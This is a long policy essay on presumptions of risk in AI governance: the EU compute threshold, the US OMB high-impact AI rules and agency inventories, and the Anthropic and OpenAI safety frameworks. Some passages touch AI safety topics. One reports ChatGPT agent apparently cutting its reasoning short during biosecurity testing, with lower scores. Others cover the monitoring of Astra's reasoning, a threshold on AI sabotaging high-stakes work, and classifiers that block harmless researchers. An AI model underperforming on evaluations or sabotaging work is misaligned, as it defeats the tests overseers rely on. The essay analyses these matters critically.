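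Pachocki proposes loss, also expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure for safety standards. It would capture efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among reasoning models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity still rise 52% as fast as frontier capabilities. The EU's count does include reinforcement learning. Loss is also harder to compare between companies, because it depends on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

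Developers of the most advanced models probably still use far more than 10^25 operations to train them, since they combine better methods with larger training runs. The threshold should therefore continue to cover the models that the Act's definition targets. As efficiency improves, it will also cover more models that are no longer close to the frontier, restricting them needlessly unless their providers can rebut the presumption. More models below the threshold will also reach capabilities once considered risky enough to regulate.

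### A number that is cheap to check

The best argument for the threshold is that it is practical to apply. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. A unit that size would struggle to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, but it can check a provider's computing figure against chip records and cloud bills. The provider knows the approximate figure before training, while capability tests require a model. A provider also cannot lower the figure by rewriting its advertising, as it might to escape Annex III.

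Most small companies also fall below the threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training the 1.8 × 10^25 model would cost about $20 million in computing alone. A company with that budget can afford to notify the Commission, though the evaluations and security work will cost considerably more than the notification.

These advantages justify using computation to decide which models to examine first. They are a weaker reason to ignore models below the threshold, so it matters greatly whether the Commission uses its power to designate smaller models. The Commission has to justify each of those designations itself, with the same small staff.

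California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 200-billion-parameter model would use less than a fifth of that. The higher threshold burdens fewer harmless models but misses a larger number of capable ones. The law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It uses the threshold as a definition, so developers cannot argue that a model above it is an exception, and officials cannot designate a dangerous model below it. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates each year, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

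## AI presumed high-impact in US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has listed uses of AI that it presumes need safeguards, such as screening job applicants and assessing asylum seekers. An agency can rebut the presumption by writing to its own chief AI officer, so the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the strict rules apply. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can reject a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk.

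Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI, so outsiders can see how they classify individual systems and how those classifications changed around a deadline in April 2026. The EU's duties for listed uses have not begun yet, so these inventories are some of the best available evidence on how a presumption of higher risk for AI works in practice.

### The 2024 and 2025 memoranda

The Biden administration introduced the presumption in March 2024 with OMB memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum listed 14 kinds of use presumed to affect safety and 14 presumed to affect rights. The presumption applied if an agency used AI, or expected to use it, "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity.

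Only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use was an exception. The officer had to complete a risk assessment of the particular system, send OMB the decision and supporting evidence within 30 days, and certify every year that the decision still held. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the safeguards or stop using the AI, although OMB could grant an extension of up to a year.

The Trump administration replaced this memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merges the two groups into one, called "high-impact", and lists 15 categories. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, decisions about benefits, and federal hiring. It drops a few of the 2024 categories, such as detecting emotions and recommending measures to protect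 children.

An agency with a high-impact AI use must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. The 2024 memo also required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but that requirement no longer applies.

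The 2025 memo offers three ways to avoid some or all of these duties.

| Way out | Who decides | What it takes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | "An appropriate agency official" | Written notice to the chief AI officer that the use does not meet the definition of high-impact | No required safeguards |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A risk assessment showing that a safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations; a report to OMB within 30 days; yearly recertification | The agency can skip that safeguard but not the others |
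| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Certification, limited scale and duration, and a choice for the people affected where possible | Safeguards only where practicable |

A determination rebuts the presumption and is much easier to obtain than a waiver. An official can remove all the safeguards with a written notice, but the chief AI officer has to complete a risk assessment to waive just one. Waivers are unsurprisingly rare. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 agency compliance plans, none of which reported an approved waiver.

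OMB sees a determination only if it asks for it, but the memo requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and the reason for it. The form used for the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* has a column for that reason. The chief AI officer can reverse a determination at any time. But the memo creates no rights for the public, so a rejected job applicant can't use it to challenge an agency's classification in court, whereas a Glovo rider could get a Spanish judge to examine the company's evidence.

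By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the safeguards for every high-impact use and "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. These duties do not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems.

### What the presumption leaves open

Under the 2025 memo, a use of AI is high-impact if it meets two conditions. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as a person's rights, safety or access to a job. A useful presumption would let officials assume that a use on the list meets both conditions.

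But the list covers only "AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Read literally, this requires an agency to establish that the AI is a principal basis before the presumption applies. The presumption then adds only that the decision matters, which hardly anyone would dispute about hiring someone or detaining an immigrant. It doesn't help with the difficult question of how much the AI contributed.

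The 2024 memo's definitions used the same "principal basis" test, but the memo mostly avoided this problem because significant influence was enough to trigger the presumption. If an AI score significantly influenced detention decisions, the agency had to treat it as affecting people's rights unless the chief AI officer found that it was not a principal basis for those decisions. Under a literal reading of the 2025 memo, an official who is unsure whether the score is a principal basis can say the presumption never applied, mark the system "not high-impact" and file nothing.

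Many agencies instead treat a listed use as presumed high-impact and then argue that the AI is not a principal basis. This gives the presumption some effect, since the agency at least has to write down its argument, but the presumption works only because agencies ignore part of the memo's wording.

The test is hard to apply, even for an agency that wants to get it right. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but according to a footnote, AI can be part of a listed process without being a principal basis for the result. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). That question would also cover many harmless tools, such as one that corrects the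 spelling in an asylum officer's notes, so the policy would need a workable way to exempt them. But an official could usually answer it without guessing what a colleague was thinking.

### The 2025 inventory

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Nearly half of the 445 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not to be". AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tabulation of OMB's data, confirms that the 445 do not include the 110.

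Dividing 110 by 555 suggests that agencies rebut the presumption about 20% of the time. That figure is unreliable for several reasons:

- The 445 may include uses outside the 15 categories. An agency has to treat any use that meets the definition as high-impact, so some of these uses may never have needed the presumption.
- Agencies can leave a use out of the 110 by marking it simply "not high-impact". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plans to have AI read scholarship essays for future nurses and "do the first cut at scoring". It flagged this use for safeguards in 2024 but did not even mark it as presumed high-impact in 2025.
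- Offices label similar uses differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marked uses as presumed but not high-impact if the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) marked such uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis.
- The 110 are claims that nobody outside the agency has necessarily examined. With the FDA's pediatric waivers, a regulator has at least considered each request.

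Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the source of the contrast between ICE and CBP, gives an even clearer example from the Justice Department. Two offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one marked it high-impact. Unless the offices use it very differently, one of them is wrong.

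Brookings also examined whether agencies had dropped safeguards when the rules changed, by matching more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent designation and 32 lost it. Eight other matched uses gained one, including some in health care billing and diagnosis. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

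This is fairly reassuring about the systems Brookings could match. However, the comparison is missing 144 (41%) of the 351 uses agencies flagged in 2024. Some of these have probably ended, and others appear under new names. Matching by name is therefore likely to miss relabelling, since an agency might change a use's name.

In 2024, HHS listed a tool called "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", which was meant to extract information from reports about the safety of migrant children released from HHS care and recommend which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry called "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", which does not mention priorities, and HHS determined that this use was not high-impact. If HHS removed the recommendations from the tool, it made the tool less influential and had a good reason to reclassify it, but if it only removed them from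 the description, itiust relabelled the tool. The entries described in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* don't show which happened.

HHS classed only two of its 447 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59% of uses at Veterans Affairs and 36% at Justice. Different missions explain some of this, but HHS works on medicine and public health, and the definition of high-impact covers "human health and safety". None of the four uses HHS flagged in 2024 kept the designation.

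Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. It counted a safeguard marked "in progress" as missing, which seems fair for a system already in use. But agencies had to publish these inventories by 28 January 2026 and had until April to finish the safeguards, so the figure mainly shows how much work remained shortly before the deadline.

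According to AI Analytics, agencies had answered the question about testing for 127 of the 445 high-impact uses and said that testing was complete for 45. They reported an established appeal process for only 16. Missing answers are not necessarily violations, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires this information only for fully deployed uses. This limit also gives agencies a reason to describe a system as a pilot or as still in development.

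### Around the April 2026 deadline

When the deadline passed, an agency that had not finished the safeguards for a high-impact system could complete them, stop using the system or change its label. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Homeland Security did not publish its updated AI inventory until July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The table gives the most likely explanation for the main changes.

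| Agency and system | Change | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: two Microsoft Copilot tools | High-impact to not high-impact | Honest correction, but unexplained |
| Environmental Protection Agency: records management | High-impact to not high-impact | Honest correction |
| Veterans Affairs: four uses | Deployed to pre-deployment or retired | Withdrawal |
| CBP: Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact to presumed but not high-impact; safeguard entries deleted | Unclear |
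| Citizenship and Immigration Services: visa database search | High-impact to presumed but not high-impact, with a reason | Correction, if the reason is accurate |
| ICE: License Plate Capture and Analysis | Deployed to pilot; safeguard entries deleted | Relabelling |
| ICE: Hurricane Score and résumé screening | Retired | Withdrawal |
| ICE: live translation | Pre-deployment to deployed | Late correction |
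| Transportation Security Administration: Answer Engine | Raised to high-impact | Honest correction |

The Energy Department's only deployed high-impact uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The original label was probably too cautious, because a general office assistant is usually not a principal basis for decisions about anyone. Still, the department changed the label around the deadline and did not respond to questions. Copilot can also summarise a job application or a safety report, so the right label depends on how Oak Ridge staff use it.

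The department was also one of the few agencies to use a waiver, which let a document-search tool at Los Alamos skip an independent review. But it classed the tool as not high-impact, and a tool in that class needs neither the review nor a waiver. This looks more like confusion about the rules than evasion.

The Environmental Protection Agency's change also seems reasonable, since managing records rarely decides anything about a person. After the deadline, the agency's remaining deployed high-impact system still had not met all the requirements. Under the memo, the agency should have stopped using it, but it said only that it was checking the status of its AI and would correct any problems.

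The Department of Veterans Affairs offers the best evidence that the deadline produced real compliance. It filled in the safeguard information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and rolled back or retired four others. If staff actually stopped using those four, the department withdrew them rather than relabelling them. It also kept the high-impact designation on many systems when it could have argued that a doctor makes the final decision. However, its answers are self-reported, and Friedler said that its 2025 inventory gave less detail about risk management than the previous year's.

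Homeland Security's record is more mixed. ICE's licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025, and every safeguard entry for it read "in progress". The July inventory listed it as a pilot without explanation and no longer included those entries. Without the pilot label, ICE would have had to comply with the safeguards or stop using the tool, because tracking vehicles over time in public places is presumed high-impact. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration. ICE could have shrunk the programme to qualify, but there is no sign that it did, so it more likely just changed the label.

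The decision by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to downgrade its traveller identity tool from high-impact is hard to judge. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it perhaps "the most troubling entry" because CBP had filled in the safeguard information and then erased it. But an agency that has already done most of the safeguard work gains less from moving to a category with lighter requirements, and CBP may have concluded that its first classification was wrong. Whatever its motive, CBP should have published its reasons.

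The department did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database. It said that immigration officers use the tool as an advanced search of visa applicants' data and that the results are not a principal basis for any decision. But the tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and the explanation would be wrong for any application that an officer refused mainly because of a face match. To judge the explanation, an outsider would need to know how officers use the matches.

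ICE retired two AI tools used in decisions about individuals. Hurricane Score, in use since 2019, rated from one to five how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. The other tool, in use only since January 2026, screened résumés. Homeland Security also retired a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. Retiring a tool ends any risk it posed, but can also lead to deaths if the tool worked well. The inventory doesn't record how well any of these tools worked or why the agencies dropped them, so these retirements can't count as clear successes for the presumption.

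The updated inventory also corrected ICE's entry for a translation tool used in immigration interviews, which had been listed as not yet deployed although it had been in use since June 2025. The new entry described the tool's risks and the steps ICE had taken to reduce them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) voluntarily moved a screening tool called Answer Engine into the stricter high-impact category. TSA marked the appeal process as "not applicable", but Bowman objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from flying.

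Criticism of Homeland Security continued into the autumn. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. OMB had the power to ask for the reasoning behind every downgrade, but the inventories don't show whether it did.

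### Screening résumés

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies in its 27 August memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that many hiring tools do not need the high-impact label. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that agencies were too often "defaulting to the view" that any AI in hiring was high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

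Suppose an agency wants AI to read résumés and check whether applicants meet the minimum qualifications for a job. OPM agrees that this use is presumed high-impact, because the list includes pre-employment screening. It then asks whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. In its view, the output typically is not, provided that:

1. The AI finds and summarises the relevant parts of the application, and identifies the document behind each point.
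2. An authorised official reviews the whole application, including but not limited to the summary, and decides whether the applicant qualifies.
3. The official justifies the decision from the application itself and would reach the same result without the summary.
4. The agency checks the AI's accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to applicants it would exclude.

OPM says a use of AI is high-impact despite formal review if officials in practice approve whatever the AI produces. It takes a similar approach to tools that score or rank applicants. Unlike in the EU, these tools can avoid the stricter category if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and confirms that the plan yields that score.

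OPM's test is sensible in principle because it depends on what officials do, not on their job titles. But its conditions remove much of the reason for using the AI. If 400 people apply and a full review takes 15 minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours. An official who reads only a two-minute summary of each application finishes in about 13 hours, but the AI is then a principal basis for the decisions. If the summary instead helps the official find the right pages, a proper review might take eight minutes, or 53 hours for all 400. The agency can honestly claim that saving of 47 hours. To save the other 40, it has to either accept the high-impact designation or overstate how much its officials review.

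Accepting the high-impact designation may often be the better choice. The agency would have to test the tool, assess its effects and offer an appeal where appropriate, but much of that work could serve many rounds of hiring. OPM reminds agencies that the designation does not prohibit them from using a tool.

An agency could also test whether its officials really review the applications. It might plant 20 false statements in the summaries, each saying that a qualified applicant lacks a required degree. Catching 18 would suggest that the officials' own reading determines the results, while catching only three would suggest that the AI does. Under OPM's model wording, an agency will revisit its determination if audits show that the review isn't working, but the memo does not require this kind of test. An agency completes the memo's template by describing the workflow and ticking a box, so it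 could describe an ideal process without ever measuring how its officials work in practice.

Quinn Anex-Ries, another CDT analyst, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected to its treatment of tools that assess individual applicants. Such a tool can summarise a candidate and recommend a decision, which will influence the result, and still not be subject to the required safeguards. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, calls the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". Friedler thinks it confuses some officials and gives others a loophole.

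OPM and its critics may each be right about different agencies. The Labor Department's only high-impact use was a tool that removes personal information from documents, and Veterans Affairs gave the label to a call-centre voice bot. These labels may restrict the tools needlessly, depending on how the departments use them. HHS may have made the opposite error, since it labelled only two of its 447 uses high-impact. Guidance that makes the label easier to avoid could help an agency that applies it too widely, but it is likely to make things worse at an agency that already avoids it.

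The OPM memo is not binding, and agencies remain responsible for their own determinations. A use that is not high-impact must still follow existing rules on veterans' preference, disability access, privacy and record-keeping. OPM also says it will look at AI when it oversees the hiring powers it delegates to agencies. That could let someone outside an agency compare its description of human review with the applications and records in its files. However, OPM is also adding AI to its own hiring software and urging agencies to adopt the technology without waiting.

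## AI companies that assume a dangerous capability they cannot rule out

The White House wrote the presumption of high impact, and federal agencies decide whether it applies to their own AI. AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "broadly similar" frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026).

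In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a product under stricter safeguards without establishing that it needed them. Neither company could determine from its tests whether its product could help a novice make a biological weapon, so each assumed that it could. Each company had set the threshold for stricter safeguards, organised the tests and judged the results, and could change the threshold later.

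### From threshold to safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability at which a model's existing safeguards are no longer enough, and sets out the safeguards each threshold requires. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models had the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

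Under Anthropic's policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold for stricter safeguards, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The burden of persuasion was therefore on anyone arguing for lighter safeguards. Under the opposite default, a company would keep the lighter safeguards until tests showed that the model had crossed the threshold.

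Anthropic required full testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective computation, which also counts gains in efficiency, or six months of accumulated improvements. One internal team ran the tests and another criticised its report, then the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic was classifying its own models, though with more internal argument than a federal official's written notice requires.

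### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released two models in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the tests the company used to decide on the models' safeguards. For the virology scores in the table, each model had five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score relative to people with only the internet | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
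| First multi-step virology task | Threshold ruled out below 50%, reached above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second multi-step virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

In the planning trial, groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made critical errors.

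Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was reasonable with such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, a difference well within the 13-point margin either way that Anthropic gave for that score, the ratio would have been 2.9.

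The trial was also better suited to ruling out a dangerous capability than to confirming one. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, and the cut-off was five times. Anthropic gave an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the groups' scores, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

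The other results conflicted. Opus 4 passed the upper cut-off on one virology task and fell between the two cut-offs on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, though its mistakes would still have caused many people to fail. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic considered the hand grading unreliable. The image test was no longer informative because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on it.

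Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and released it under ASL-3. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, although it scored above the 50% cut-off for ruling out the threshold on both virology tasks. Anthropic noted that these scores were below 80%, and Deloitte found the model similar to its predecessor. The overall judgement may well have been right, but a score below 80% shows only that the test did not establish the capability, whereas the policy's presumption required Anthropic to show that the capability was absent.

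More testing of this kind would probably not have cleared Opus 4. When the possible harm is catastrophic, rebutting the presumption takes extremely strong evidence, which a trial with ten people in each group cannot provide.

The decision was also easier because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply the stricter protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary, so that it could practise before they became compulsory. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of biological material. Anthropic also offered rewards for reporting jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), limited how fast data could leave its network, and added systems requiring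 two people to authorise sensitive actions.

Anthropic called the classification provisional and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. By February 2026 the biological evidence was still ambiguous. The company had supported a large laboratory study, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Its current policy keeps the ASL-3 protections in place, so an assumption meant to be temporary has lasted for lack of evidence to rebut it.

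### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including High and Critical. In biology, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and completes tasks for its user, was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, acknowledges that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

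The company reasoned that its previous models had been close to the High threshold, so several recent improvements that might each look minor could together take a model over it. A company that compared each model only with the one before might never notice that a model had crossed the threshold. Medical devices have the same problem when there is a long chain of predicates, the earlier devices with which new ones are compared.

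ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed:

- On 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with doctorates.
- On hands-on laboratory knowledge, it beat 80% of experts individually but not the experts' consensus.
- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.
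- On 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, it did no better than o3.

Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that had no safeguards. They thought that it could save trained researchers days of work, but that an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of its errors could have set back even a fairly experienced person by months.

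Low scores on such tests are weak evidence that a model is safe. During testing by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the agent apparently switched from long searches to answering after a single short step of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. This uncertainty is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent.

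*Risky Business*, a paper from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for giving a model a precautionary classification without definitive evidence that it had a dangerous capability. OpenAI then gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification.

### Cybersecurity and Astra

In July 2025 ChatGPT agent was still below High in cybersecurity. It did about as well as o3 on more than 100 hacking challenges, and none of the models tested could break into a simulated online retailer's network without being given part of the solution. According to AI Productivity, by early 2026 OpenAI was adding safeguards for High capability, first to the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex and then to the general-purpose GPT-5.4.

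On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the next level, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

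OpenAI reached this conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of preliminary results. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) no longer expresses uncertainty and describes Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical.

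OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in less than four weeks, while Anthropic's doubt about biology lasted at least nine months. This is likely because testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds, but they need volunteers, equipment and months of work to learn whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. A precautionary classification is more likely to stay temporary when a quick and realistic test exists.

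Astra also shows that even reaching the Critical level does not prevent a release. The threshold determines which safeguards OpenAI must have, and the company decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

### What the safeguards cost

The main benefit was that Anthropic deployed the classifiers sooner. If it had waited for proof, it would still have been waiting in February 2026, and Opus 4 and its successors would have run without the classifiers for those nine months. Nobody can say how many attacks the classifiers prevented in that time, if any. In Anthropic's own tests, the ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer to the biology requests. Across all subjects tested, the share of harmless responses to clearly harmful requests rose only from 98.43% to 98.76%, because the model already refused nearly all of them.

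The most obvious drawback is that safeguards block harmless requests, and the published refusal rates are of little use in measuring how often this happens. Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.45% for Sonnet 3.7. But the sample questions are about topics such as storing ammunition at home, and the results for harmless requests, unlike those for harmful ones, do not show Opus 4 with its new safeguards separately. A virologist is much more likely than the average user to trigger a biology classifier.

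Anthropic expected its classifiers to produce some false positives and lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions. Applicants must have, among other things, an established relationship with the company and a record of following its rules. A large laboratory can meet these requirements more easily than a graduate student or a new company. Anthropic later described the burden of ASL-3 on its own operations as reasonable, but that leaves out the burden on researchers whose work the classifiers interrupt.

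There is little evidence that caution slowed AI research. OpenAI's pause covered only the work that did not meet its new rules, and the company released Astra 27 days after announcing the pause. Anthropic had prepared its safeguards in advance. On this evidence, both companies were right to act before they had proof. The choice was fairly easy, though, because the safeguards were affordable and the products still went on sale. A presumption that required a company to stop selling its best model would be a much harder test of its commitment.

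### Rewriting the thresholds

A company under pressure can also change the threshold or the safeguards. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In March the company had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. A forum post from the day the news of ASL-3 came out stated the obvious suspicion in its title, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

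Anthropic justified the insider change by arguing that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. Few employees could steal a model, it reasoned, so they hardly affected the risk. This is plausible, but the company could have made the argument months earlier. Because the change came days before the standard first applied, it looked like an adjustment to fit the security Anthropic already had.

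The larger rewrite of Anthropic's policy came on 24 February 2026. Several smaller revisions followed, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since July.

| Capability in May 2025 | Capability in July 2026 | Change in Anthropic's own duties |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Kept for chemical and biological weapons; the others are not listed | ASL-3 protections continue |
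| Substantially helping a moderately funded state weapons programme | Replacing the rare experts that a well-funded team would need for new chemical or biological weapons | The company had expected to require ASL-4; now at least ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Doing all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Dropped; a new threshold covers AI that could plausibly sabotage high-stakes work | A required safety argument becomes part of regular risk reports |
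| Dramatically speeding up AI progress | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress | At least ASL-4 security becomes research projects, monitoring and reports |
| Sophisticated cyberattacks (under study, with no fixed threshold) | Not listed | No specific safeguard at a threshold |

The timing of the third change, which removed the entry-level researcher threshold, raises the same suspicion. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached this threshold, and that its judgement relied on assessments more subjective than it would like. It still concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold.

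Anthropic gave up less than the dates suggest. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written argument that the model would not cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and had just published a report on sabotage risk that made much of the required argument. The threshold's replacement also applies as soon as sabotage is plausible, which may be before a model would have crossed the old threshold.

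The changes to the higher thresholds matter more. Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a dangerous model without safeguards that made the risk acceptable. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are in the second group. It says if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. It also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

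GovAI concludes that a company does better to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. I think this is more honest, but it does little for anyone who was relying on the commitment. Uber had to win a statewide vote to escape California's presumption of employment, whereas Anthropic can revise its commitments with only its board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps choose the directors. Anthropic does publish each revision with its reasons, which lets critics compare the dates.

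The burden of proof has also moved. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards whenever it could not show that a model was below a threshold. For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, the ASL-3 protections now stay on whether or not it can show this. For automated research, a model crosses the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has, so doubt alone no longer triggers stricter safeguards.

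The new policy still requires a report every three to six months that sets out the risks and explains why the benefits justify them. This resembles a burden of production, since Anthropic must produce the report but can proceed without ruling out the danger. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

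The July revision narrowed the automated-research threshold further. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but help from AI doubled it again. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because the overall pace would be unchanged. The company intends the threshold to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, which it admits has been hard to define.

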